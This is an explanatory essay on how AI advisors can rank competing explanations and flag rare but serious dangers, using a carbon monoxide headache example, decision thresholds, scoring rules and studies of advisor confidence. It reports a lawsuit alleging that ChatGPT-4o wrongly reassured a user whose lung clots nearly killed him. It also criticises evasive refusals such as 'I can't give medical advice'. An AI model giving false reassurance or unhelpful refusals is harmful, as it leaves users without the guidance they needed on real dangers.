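# How AI advisors can present competing explanations and unlikely but serious possibilities without seeming evasive

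## The problem, with one question answered four ways

AI advisors are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, that people consult for explanations and recommendations. A user might ask what a symptom means, whether a landlord can keep a deposit, or why a car will not start. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says more than 40 million people a day use it for health information (Michigan Public, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). Many of the questions people ask AI advisors have more than one plausible answer, and the user's message seldom contains enough information to tell which is right. An alternative hypothesis is an explanation, other than the leading one, that the known facts do not rule out. Doctors rank the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms in a list called a differential diagnosis, then shorten it with questions and tests.

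An overconfident advisor expresses more certainty than its accuracy warrants, and the user may stop looking for other causes. An advisor that hedges excessively expresses more doubt than the evidence warrants, or adds caveats that would change nobody's belief or action, and the user may decide that it is dodging the question. Avoiding both errors is hardest with an unlikely but serious possibility, one that would cause great harm if it were true and the user ignored it.

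Suppose a user writes, "I get a headache every evening at home. Why?" Eye strain, tension and dehydration are all likely. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler is unlikely, but it can kill, and it has no colour or smell. Britain's National Health Service lists headache among the symptoms on its *Carbon monoxide poisoning* page and says symptoms may worsen in the affected building and ease outside it. Public Health England's *Diagnosing Poisoning* (2015), a short guide for doctors, calls the gas a "mimic" of migraine, tension headache and flu. The UK Health Security Agency still hosts the guide on its *Carbon monoxide (CO)* page (2013, last updated November 2025).

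In *Screening patients for unintentional carbon monoxide exposure in the Emergency Department*, Jarman, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) tested the blood of 4,175 patients who came to four English hospitals with symptoms that the gas can cause, including chest pain, headache and fainting. They found a raised level in 26, or 0.62%. They also cite 20 deaths from accidental poisoning, excluding fires, in England and Wales in 2020. Emergency patients differ from people who type a question at home, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how likely the gas is to explain those people's symptoms.

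### Four replies

An advisor could simply name the likeliest cause:

> Your headaches come from eye strain. Rest your eyes after work and they should stop.

The user can act on this immediately, and most of the time it will do no harm. But if the boiler is leaking gas, they will keep breathing it while they rest their eyes, with no reason to wonder why their partner has a headache too. A lawsuit against OpenAI, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), describes a real conversation of roughly this kind. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT-4o attributed tenderness in his groin to his long-standing gut and pelvic trouble and called it "not something dangerous", hours before clots in his lungs nearly killed him. These are one side's allegations, and they concern months of conversation as well as that reply.

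A more cautious advisor might refer the user elsewhere:

> There are many possible causes of headaches. Please see a doctor.

Nothing in this answer is false, and the NHS's *Headaches* page also tells people who regularly get headaches to see a GP. But the user probably knew that already. They still don't know whether to go tonight or next month, or what to tell the GP, and they keep sleeping in the house in the meantime.

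The advisor could also list everything:

> Headaches can come from a cold, stress, alcohol, bad posture, eyesight problems, skipped meals, dehydration, too many painkillers, hormonal changes, migraine, carbon monoxide or a brain tumour.

The first nine items are those on the NHS headaches page, which lists them in no stated order and leaves out carbon monoxide. The longer list includes carbon monoxide, which could kill the user, but puts it eleventh, between migraine and a tumour. A user could look up all twelve causes, but will more likely pick the one they already suspected or the one that frightens them most.

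Finally, the advisor could rank a few causes and help the user tell them apart:

> The most likely causes are eye strain and tension, which build up over a working day, followed by not drinking enough. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler is unlikely, but it can kill, and it would also cause headaches at home when the heating is on. Does anyone else at home get headaches, and do yours stop when you go out? If either answer is yes, you should turn the boiler off, go outside and get medical advice before you go back in. If not, it's still worth fitting a carbon monoxide alarm, and seeing a doctor if the headaches continue.

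This reply is more than six times as long as the one that blamed eye strain, and it gives the user something to do for each hypothesis. It ranks the hypotheses by likelihood and flags the danger separately, because carbon monoxide is the least likely cause but the most urgent. The closing instructions are a form of safety-netting, which means telling someone which signs should make them seek help, where to go and how soon.

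The two questions come from the Public Health England guide, which also has questions about appliance maintenance and alarms. The two questions don't fully separate the causes. Feeling better outdoors also fits eye strain, because going out takes the user away from the screen as well as the boiler. Headaches in other members of the household are better evidence, but that question doesn't help someone who lives alone.

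Jarman and colleagues tried the guide's four questions on their patients. Of the 3,240 who gave complete answers, 21 had a raised blood level of carbon monoxide, and 11 of those screened positive. So did 1,172 people with normal levels, partly because having no alarm was enough to count as a positive. Reassuring answers to all four questions lowered the chance of a raised level only from about 1 in 154 to about 1 in 206. Blood levels are a poor measure of exposure, however, because they halve within hours of leaving the gas. When engineers visited patients' homes, they found carbon monoxide in one and a faulty or suspect appliance in 21 more, and 19 of those 22 patients had normal blood levels. A yes to either question is therefore a reason to act, but the reply recommends an alarm either way because two noes do not rule out carbon monoxide.

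A check like this can matter more than mentioning the danger. In *ChatGPT sent me to the ER*, benorenstein describes waking with pain in his head, neck and jaw, which ChatGPT attributed to tooth-grinding. Its first reply also mentioned a torn neck artery as a remote possibility, but he dismissed the alternatives as too rare to worry about. The next evening his eyelid drooped, and he accepted ChatGPT's offer to list the signs that should send him to hospital. One was a smaller pupil on the affected side. He saw it in the mirror and went to hospital, where a scan confirmed the tear. This is only one story, and people who check their pupils and find nothing don't write about it. Still, he had known about the possible tear for a day and a half without acting on it.

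### Doubt, alternatives, refusals and warnings

An advisor can admit doubt, name alternatives, decline to answer or warn of danger without doing the other three. People often lump the four together, perhaps because cautious replies tend to contain all of them.

The answer "It is probably eye strain, but I can't be sure" expresses doubt without naming an alternative. It uses hedges, which are words or clauses that weaken a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". An advisor might instead say "I am 70% sure that it is eye strain". This is verbalized confidence, confidence expressed in a model's output as a number or in words. Whether users should believe the number depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If a well-calibrated advisor says 70% to a thousand users, about 700 of them should have eye strain. Calibration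 alone does not solve the headache problem, because the user still doesn't know what the other 30% could be. The person with the leaking boiler is among the other 300 users, and even a perfectly calibrated advisor might not mention boilers to them.

The source of the doubt affects how the advisor should handle it. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sources. The world may vary, as driving times across Manhattan do, so an honest answer gives a range. The model may lack knowledge, for instance about a car released after its training, and it can say so or look the facts up. Or the question may leave something out, in which case the paper recommends asking the user or giving all the plausible answers. The evening headache mostly belongs to this third group. Even a model with flawless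 medical knowledge would not know whether the user's partner also has headaches, which the user could tell it in a few words.

An advisor can name alternatives without sounding doubtful. A doctor can say with complete assurance that a pain has one of two causes and that an X-ray will show which. An advisor who declines to answer ("I can't give medical advice") expresses no doubt about the headache and may know a good deal about it. An advisor who is 99% sure of eye strain can still tell the user to leave the house if they become confused or faint. So evidence about one of these behaviors can't simply stand in for evidence about another. Users who dislike an advisor who sounds unsure may still welcome one who firmly names two possibilities.

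### A test for evasiveness

An answer is evasive if it leaves the user no better able to judge or act than before, even though the advisor could have said more. An honest "I don't know" is not evasive by this definition, because the advisor could not have said more. The list on the NHS page is not evasive there either, because a web page shows everyone the same text and, unlike a chatbot, cannot ask who else has a headache.

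Three questions help to identify an evasive reply: would it change if the facts were different, does it rank anything, and does it support a next step? The first is the most useful because anyone can test it by adding "my partner gets them too" to the message and seeing what changes. "There are many possible causes, please see a doctor" would stay the same, and with one word replaced it would also fit a question about a sore knee. It ranks nothing and offers the same next step everybody gets. The list of twelve also stays the same whatever the user adds, and it offers no next step. The ranked reply passes all three tests. If the user mentioned the partner's headaches, carbon monoxide would move to the top, and the reply would give an instruction where it now asks a question.

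Whether a reply passes the test depends on how it uses the facts, so no particular phrase is ruled out. "Go to hospital now" is also a referral, and it is a good answer to someone with a sudden, extremely painful headache. A reply can also pass and still be unsafe. The confident verdict of eye strain passes because it ranks one cause above all others and supports a next step, but it is overconfident. An advisor therefore has to avoid both evasiveness and overconfidence, and one graded only on evasiveness could score well by being overconfident.

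### What users feel and what they do

Researchers can test whether a style of reply works by measuring trust or reliance. Trust is a user's attitude towards an advisor, which studies usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, which studies measure by whether people follow the advice. The two can differ, since someone might find the ranked reply fussy and give it a low mark but still buy the alarm, and someone else might praise the list of twelve for its honesty and change nothing.

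People's trust in an AI can differ from their reliance on it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with an AI's advice. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated a bad assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also said they had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and recording, where possible, whether users accept, reject or verify the advice.

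The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Counting correct final decisions is not enough, because a user who already blamed eye strain and then hears "eye strain" will agree with the advisor whether or not the advice had any influence. So 20 of the 22 experiments asked for a decision both before and after the advice. This design is harder to apply to a ranked list, because it assumes advice is either correct or incorrect, and it is not obvious what "following" a list means. A user who installs an alarm, finds no gas and turns out to need glasses has used the advice well, though a simple score might count installing the alarm as an error.

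### Novices and experts

The same reply can be useless to one reader and adequate for another. A GP can use the list of twelve causes to start a differential diagnosis, ruling out some from the patient's age and history, asking about painkillers, and testing the breath for carbon monoxide if the surgery has the device. An expert, in this sense, can test each item, while a novice may be unable even to rank them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which lay people consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. The conditions they settled on were right only slightly more often than the full set of conditions the chatbots had mentioned.

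Whether someone is an expert depends on the question. A neurologist may know nothing about flues, and a heating engineer with no medical training might think of the boiler first. An advisor usually cannot tell which kind of reader it has, and the research offers limited help, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Most findings about how people cope with several possibilities therefore come from people who cannot check those possibilities.

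Several kinds of study bear on how an advisor should reply, but each leaves something out. Decision theory can help determine when a danger is worth mentioning, given how likely it is and how harmful it would be, but cannot predict how a reader will take it. Experiments on human advisers isolate the effect of admitting doubt or naming several possibilities, though people may judge a doctor and a program differently. Experiments on risk wording show what readers understand by "rare" or "1 in 10,000", but not what they would do about the risk. Experiments on AI advisors can assign people at random to different replies and record their decisions, but usually use tasks that don't put anyone's health at stake. Observation of current models shows how they actually answer, but Bean and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor simulated patients predicted how real people fared. *Signals,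 Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions. Training experiments can establish that a change in the training caused a change in the replies, but testing whether users then make better decisions requires another experiment with human participants.

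## When theory says an alternative is worth mentioning

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple rule for when to guard against a danger. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Skipping it costs L in a fraction p of cases and nothing in the rest, which averages out at pL. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when

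p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. Versions of this argument in weather forecasting go back about a century, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, applies it to decisions such as when to grit a road. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains an equivalent formula from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who advised treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the precaution above, B is L − C and H is C, so the formula reduces to C/L.

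For the evening headache, suppose, with illustrative figures, that a carbon monoxide alarm costs £25 and would avert a loss worth £100,000. The threshold is then 1 in 4,000. If there is a 1 in 500 chance that carbon monoxide is the cause, the alarm has an expected benefit of £200, eight times its price, so the advisor should raise the possibility. £100,000 is a low value to put on a life, and a higher one would strengthen the case. An unreliable alarm would weaken it, but even if the alarm worked only half the time, the threshold would be 1 in 2,000, still well below 1 in 500.

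Now suppose that a brain tumour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the cause, and that a £400 scan would avert the same loss. The scan's expected benefit is only £10, so the advisor shouldn't recommend it. Instead, it should tell the user what sign would be a reason to come back. The scan becomes worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 250, so the sign should be one that makes a tumour about forty times more likely. A first seizure might do that, but one bad night would not. Mentioning the sign takes only a sentence, so a danger can deserve a mention even when the obvious precaution against it isn't worth the money.

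### Questions that could change the decision

An alternative can also be worth mentioning if it suggests a test that would distinguish between the hypotheses. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaces the single threshold with two for this reason. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test first in between. The easiest test for a chatbot is usually to ask the user a question.

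The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for language models. The model estimates how well things would turn out if it acted now, and how well they would turn out on average if it asked the user a question and then acted on the answer. It asks the question if the expected improvement outweighs the user's time and effort.

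Suppose the shops are shut, and the only precaution available tonight is to sleep in a hotel and have the boiler checked in the morning, for £300. The threshold is now 1 in 333, so a 1 in 500 chance of carbon monoxide doesn't justify leaving. The advisor asks whether everyone else at home gets headaches on the same evenings. Suppose the answer would be yes in half of households with a leak and in 1 in 200 of those without. The ratio of these proportions, called the likelihood ratio, is 100, and it measures how strongly a yes favors carbon monoxide over the other causes. If the answer is yes, the advisor multiplies the odds by this ratio, so 1 to 499 becomes 100 to 499, a probability of about 1 in 6.

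| Cause | Before asking | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye strain | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| Tension | 39.8% | 33% | 40% |
| Dehydration | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.2% | 17% | 0.1% |

If the user answers yes, carbon monoxide passes dehydration to become the third most likely explanation. The instructions should still address it first, because its 17% probability is more than fifty times the threshold for leaving the house. A user who isn't asked the question stays at home, with an expected loss of £200. Asking it leads the user to leave after a yes, which halves that loss and adds less than £2 on average in hotel and boiler bills, since a yes is rare. The question is therefore worth about £98 and takes a few seconds to type. But it is worth nothing to someone who is only deciding whether to buy an alarm, because the alarm is a good buy after either answer.

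Real questions can be much less informative than this one. Judged against blood tests, a positive result on the screening questions Jarman and colleagues tried had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, which would raise the probability of carbon monoxide from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 350. That is still below the threshold for going to a hotel, so the question would no longer affect whether the user stayed or left.

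A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful. Asking exactly where the head hurts might help tell eye strain from tension, but if the advice for both is to rest, the user gains nothing by answering. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes systems that ask questions until they are confident enough for this reason. The paper's system asks only when the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning test with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

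Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, on tasks that included medical diagnosis. But their scoring gave 10 points for identifying any of 15 diseases, so a model gained nothing extra by catching a deadly one. Both systems also look only one question ahead. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing the best single question at each step can fail when no single answer would be decisive but several together would.

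### What users read into a hedge or a warning

An advisor can use these calculations to decide what to raise, but users also draw conclusions from the fact that it raised something. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) proposed that hearers assume speakers are cooperating, and he described cooperation with a set of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear and brief. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a belief that would explain why a cooperative speaker made it. Grice called what the speaker implies in this way an implicature.

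Two of Grice's examples show how a vague answer can come across. Someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. A teacher writing a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than that, so the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. Users can interpret "There are many possible causes" in either way. A user who thinks the advisor has nothing more to offer will put it down to ignorance, while one who has just watched it explain migraine in detail will suspect it of holding something back. Grice also noted that speakers can openly opt out, as in "my lips are sealed". "I can't give medical advice" similarly makes it clear that the advisor is declining, but doesn't help the user.

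Mentioning a danger can make it seem more likely than the speaker intended. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". That is true of most bank employees, so the listener assumes there is a reason for mentioning it and infers that the friend might be dishonest. Similarly, an AI advisor could truthfully say "It could be carbon monoxide" about many headaches at home, but a user may infer that something in their message pointed to carbon monoxide.

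Franke and de Jager connect this inference to decision theory in *The Relevance of Awareness*. In their example, Bob is about to bake Alice a birthday cake when she remarks that the eggs might be off. Bob reasons that she would mention this only if it ought to change his plans, so she must think bad eggs are fairly likely. Franke and de Jager score a good cake at 1, rotten eggs at −5 and no cake at 0. If Bob is sure Alice likes cake, baking stops being his best choice when the chance of bad eggs passes 1 in 6, so he can infer that she thinks the chance is higher than that.

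A user who hears about carbon monoxide can reason like Bob, but the probability they infer depends on which precaution they have in mind. Someone who thinks the advisor wants them out of the house tonight will infer a probability above 1 in 333, while someone who hears about a £25 alarm need only infer one above 1 in 4,000. So it helps to name the precaution along with the danger. The advisor can also cancel the implicature, as Grice put it, by adding something like "I mention this because it is dangerous, not because your symptoms point to it".

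Grice's theory is better at explaining implicatures than at predicting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which usually implies that not all of them do. By the same reasoning, it should also imply that it's false that several do, but nobody takes it that way. The theory also assumes a cooperative speaker, so a user who regards every warning as legal cover for the company may infer nothing about their own headache. We therefore need experiments to find out how people interpret hedges and warnings.

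### Difficulties with the threshold rule

The most obvious difficulty is that the probabilities, including the 1 in 500, are made up. This matters less when the estimate is far from the threshold. The alarm would still break even if carbon monoxide were eight times less likely, and the scan would still not be worthwhile unless a tumour were at least forty times likelier. The MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* also says that calculation can help doctors even without exact numbers. Close to the threshold, though, a small error reverses the advice, so asking a quick question helps the advisor more than refining the guess.

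A further problem for AI systems is that the probabilities usually come from the model itself. Dong and colleagues prompt the model to state them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that trustworthy estimates may not exist, and have a language model propose a few hypotheses and score how well each fits the conversation. Neither method can weigh a hypothesis that the model never generates, such as "faulty boiler", however large the potential loss.

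The rule also covers only one danger at a time. Twenty serious conditions might each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the headache. If a GP appointment costs the user £50 in time and travel, and would avert a £100,000 loss from any of them, it is worth suggesting when the chance of such a condition is above 1 in 2,000. Each condition alone falls below that threshold, but their combined probability of about 1 in 500 is above it. That justifies one sentence about seeing a doctor, but the advisor doesn't need to name all twenty conditions.

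The opposite happens when many dangers pass the threshold and each needs its own precaution. Each warning is worth giving on its own, but a user who gets forty may act on none. C doesn't include the attention each warning takes. The carbon monoxide warning is worth £175 to the user after paying for the alarm. Suppose a second warning is worth £25 but leads one user in five to skip the first. Adding it gains £25 and loses £35 on average (a fifth of £175), so the advisor should leave it out even though it passes the threshold.

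People may also stop heeding warnings after repeated false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates that if six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 by responding, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should call whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten calls could then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three. The paper also models people who comply less as false alarms become more common. In one case with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.01, the best threshold for issuing a warning rose to about 30%, and using it cut expected costs by more than half.

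But this doesn't justify keeping quiet about carbon monoxide. That large saving depended on confident forecasts being common and users being only slightly intolerant of false alarms. When confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5%. Roulston and Smith also assumed the form of the link between false alarms and compliance, which they describe as poorly understood. They recommend that forecasters give honest probabilities and leave the decision to the user.

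Leaving the decision to the user also helps when people value outcomes differently. Richardson cites estimates of C/L that range from 0.01 for some decisions about aircraft fuel to 0.125 for winter road gritting, so the same forecast should prompt some users to act and not others. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the medical formula for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, and doubling that weight doubles the threshold. An advisor seldom knows what £25 or a night of worry means to a user. If it gives the rough probability, the harm and the cost of the precaution, users can apply their own thresholds.

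### Scoring stated confidence

If advisors are to state probabilities, someone has to be able to grade them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If an advisor believes there is a 70% chance that the cause is eye strain, and says so, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

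If the advisor overstates its confidence and says 90%, it does better when the cause is eye strain but much worse when it isn't, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If it understates its confidence and says 50%, it scores 0.25 whatever happens. In general, an advisor that believes p and states f expects a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The second term is zero only when f equals p, so exaggeration and excessive hedging both worsen its expected score. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means an advisor gets its best expected score by stating what it believes.

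A good Brier score on the likely answers doesn't show that the advisor mentioned a rare danger. If only the claim about eye strain is graded, a reply that also mentions the boiler gets the same score as one that doesn't. Grading every cause barely helps, because an advisor that puts carbon monoxide at 0% when the true chance is 1 in 500 worsens its expected score by only 0.002², or four millionths. Saying 90% for eye strain when the true chance is 70% worsens it ten thousand times as much. Yet that exaggeration might not change what the user does, while the 0% could leave them without a carbon monoxide alarm.

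The Brier score gives little weight to people with very low thresholds. Richardson explains that the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over quoting the long-run frequency, equals a forecast's average value to users whose thresholds (their C/L ratios) are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The user choosing an alarm has a threshold of 0.00025. For heavy rain, which fell on 2% of occasions, the forecasts had a skill score of only 0.06, although the users who gained most got about 60% of the benefit of a perfect forecast. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes scores that cover only the range of thresholds relevant to the decision. Such a score could give more weight to rare dangers, but the advisor would still have to state a probability for each one.

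Grading an advisor's safety therefore requires a separate check of the possibilities it raised and the actions it recommended. Sivanathan and colleagues note that a model can include the correct diagnosis in its list and still advise against the test that would confirm it. They want evaluations to penalize missed dangers heavily and to count unnecessary referrals, so that a model can't score well by sending everyone to hospital.

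## Experiments on human advisers who admit doubt or name several possibilities

People often prefer an overconfident adviser to a well-calibrated one. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. An adviser's confidence also affected how much the students thought the adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how often they thought the adviser had been right. Price and Stone explain this by a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people take confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy. If people always applied it, they would prefer an adviser who simply blamed the evening headache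 on eye strain to one who ranked several possible causes.

People's preference for confident advisers can reverse once they see an adviser make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments on testimony. In the one that The Psychologist describes, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know*, concluded that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is what counts in the end. People may learn to notice this match as they grow up. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly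 calibrated informants, while children of five and six considered confidence and accuracy but not whether the two matched.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the stock and witness experiments had different results because the witnesses' errors were easier to spot. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Participants rated confident advisers slightly more credible than unconfident ones when the advice was right (4.00 versus 3.67 out of 5), but less credible when it was wrong (2.23 versus 2.84).

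In a second study, with 377 people, some participants never found out how accurate their adviser was. On average, they moved their guesses 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. Whether the advice was good or bad made no detectable difference. Other participants could give up a lottery ticket to check their adviser's accuracy. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, so a confident adviser's mistakes were less likely to be discovered.

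People who ask an AI advisor about a headache are mostly in the position of the participants who never found out. If the headaches stop after a week of early nights, they still won't know whether eye strain was the cause, and someone whose boiler is leaking carbon monoxide may not learn that the advisor was wrong until they collapse. So sounding sure helps an advisor immediately, while its errors count against it later, if at all.

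People differ in how much confidence impresses them, though. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily someone questions the first answer that comes to mind. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless an adviser could reasonably be certain in that situation. Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if it was lower on average. This is encouraging for honest advisers, whose confidence will vary anyway if they are calibrated.

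### "Not sure" and "more likely"

An adviser can be sure of an uncertain forecast, just as a bookmaker may have no doubt that a team's chance of winning is 57%. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants used advice to forecast an uncertain event, then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of what participants read.

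| What the adviser said | How people judged it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Worse than a plain prediction |
| A 57 percent chance that the Cubs will win | As well as a plain prediction, or better |
| The Cubs are "more likely" to win | As well, or better |
| Two basketball teams will score between 197 and 217 points | As well, or better |
| A confident prediction qualified with "probably" | Worse |

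When choosing between advisers, most participants tended to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. They disliked advisers who said they did not know, but did not seem to mind hearing that either side could win the game.

The result for "probably" is odd, because "the Cubs will probably win" means almost the same as "the Cubs are more likely to win". Perhaps people hear "more likely" as a comparison between two outcomes and "probably" as a softened claim about one of them. If so, they should respond better to "eye strain is more likely than dehydration" than to "it's probably eye strain". This is a guess, though, and Gaertig and Simmons tested forecasts rather than diagnoses.

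These results are also hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, because their well-calibrated adviser gave probabilities too, and students still preferred the other adviser. One difference is that Price and Stone's students compared moderate probabilities with bolder ones, whereas many of Gaertig and Simmons's participants compared a probability with a flat prediction. Anyone who follows baseball knows that nobody can be certain who will win, so a flat prediction may look foolish. A flat diagnosis may look less foolish, because many patients expect a doctor to know what is wrong with them.

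In later work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people followed advice, not just whether they liked it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn a bonus for accuracy. People made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast, and in most of the studies then chose which to submit. Some saw only a best guess, for instance that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others saw the same guess with a confidence interval, in this case a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the interval were more likely to follow the adviser, although not every difference was statistically significant. The "adviser" was a statistical model in ten of the studies, so the result isn't confined to human advisers.

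Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval lets people check their own guess, and that those whose guess falls outside it may defer to the advisor. A list of possible causes could have a similar effect, whether helpful or harmful. A user whose theory isn't on the list may drop it, even if the advisor only left it out because it didn't think of it.

### When doubt means that experts disagree

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 48 articles and book chapters on how the public reacts to doubt in science news, health campaigns and similar material. These contained 68 experiments with 38,947 participants, and the results looked contradictory until Gustafson and Rice sorted them by type of uncertainty:

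- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, as in "more research is still needed".
- Technical uncertainty is a range, a probability or a margin of error.
- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or conflict within the evidence.
- Scientific uncertainty is the standing possibility that later research will change the picture.

Most of the harm came from disagreement. Seventeen of the publications reported that it had negative effects, such as weaker belief in a claim or less trust in its source, and Gustafson and Rice found none that reported positive effects. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Gaps in knowledge had mixed effects, and too few researchers had studied scientific uncertainty to say much about its effects. In one of the larger projects on the list, with five experiments and 5,633 people, doubt expressed in words slightly reduced trust,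 while doubt expressed in numbers did not. This fits the contrast between "not sure" and "57 percent".

Some individual results don't fit this summary neatly. Gustafson and Rice's list includes a study of chemical hazards in which numerical uncertainty raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. In another study, on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. These two exceptions don't overturn the pattern, but they are a reason not to take "never" literally. Many of the samples were also small, and the same message could affect people in opposite ways. In one experiment, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less supportive.

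Gustafson and Rice suggest several reasons why disagreement does the most damage. People seem to mind conflict more than vagueness. They may also average the opinions they hear, so a dissenting expert lowers the average. And when experts disagree, people learn that somebody has grounds for thinking the claim is false, which they don't learn from a margin of error.

It's unclear whether people would see several explanations from one adviser as a disagreement or as a range. The review doesn't provide direct evidence on this, because Gustafson and Rice excluded private conversations, where people usually hear such explanations. In some ways a list resembles a disagreement. Each alternative makes the leading explanation less certain, since if the cause might be carbon monoxide, it might not be eye strain. There is also no midpoint between those two causes, whereas someone who hears that two teams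 will score between 197 and 217 points can settle on 207.

On the other hand, an adviser who calls eye strain likely and carbon monoxide unlikely is dividing one set of probabilities among the causes, much as a forecaster who gives the Cubs a 57% chance leaves 43% for their opponents. There is only one expert, so people have no conflict to dislike and no separate opinions to average. On balance, a ranked list from one adviser seems closer to a range than to a disagreement between experts. But an adviser could easily lose this advantage by saying "some doctors would blame your eyes and others your boiler", which presents the list as a dispute and leaves out which cause is more likely.

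Experiments with patients are a better guide than the comparison with baseball. Fans already know who the opponents are, but a patient may never have thought of the second disease until the doctor names it.

### What patients make of a doctor's doubt

In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise, Meyer, Menon and colleagues (2018) gave each of 71 parents one of three short written scenes about a doctor discussing a case of abdominal pain that had lasted three weeks. The doctor was "not sure" of the cause, listed several diseases that could be responsible, or named a "most likely" diagnosis. Parents who read about the "not sure" doctor thought the doctor less competent, had less trust, and were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the advice than parents who read either of the other scenes. Some of these details come from *Communication of Diagnostic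 Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed this study and 18 others.

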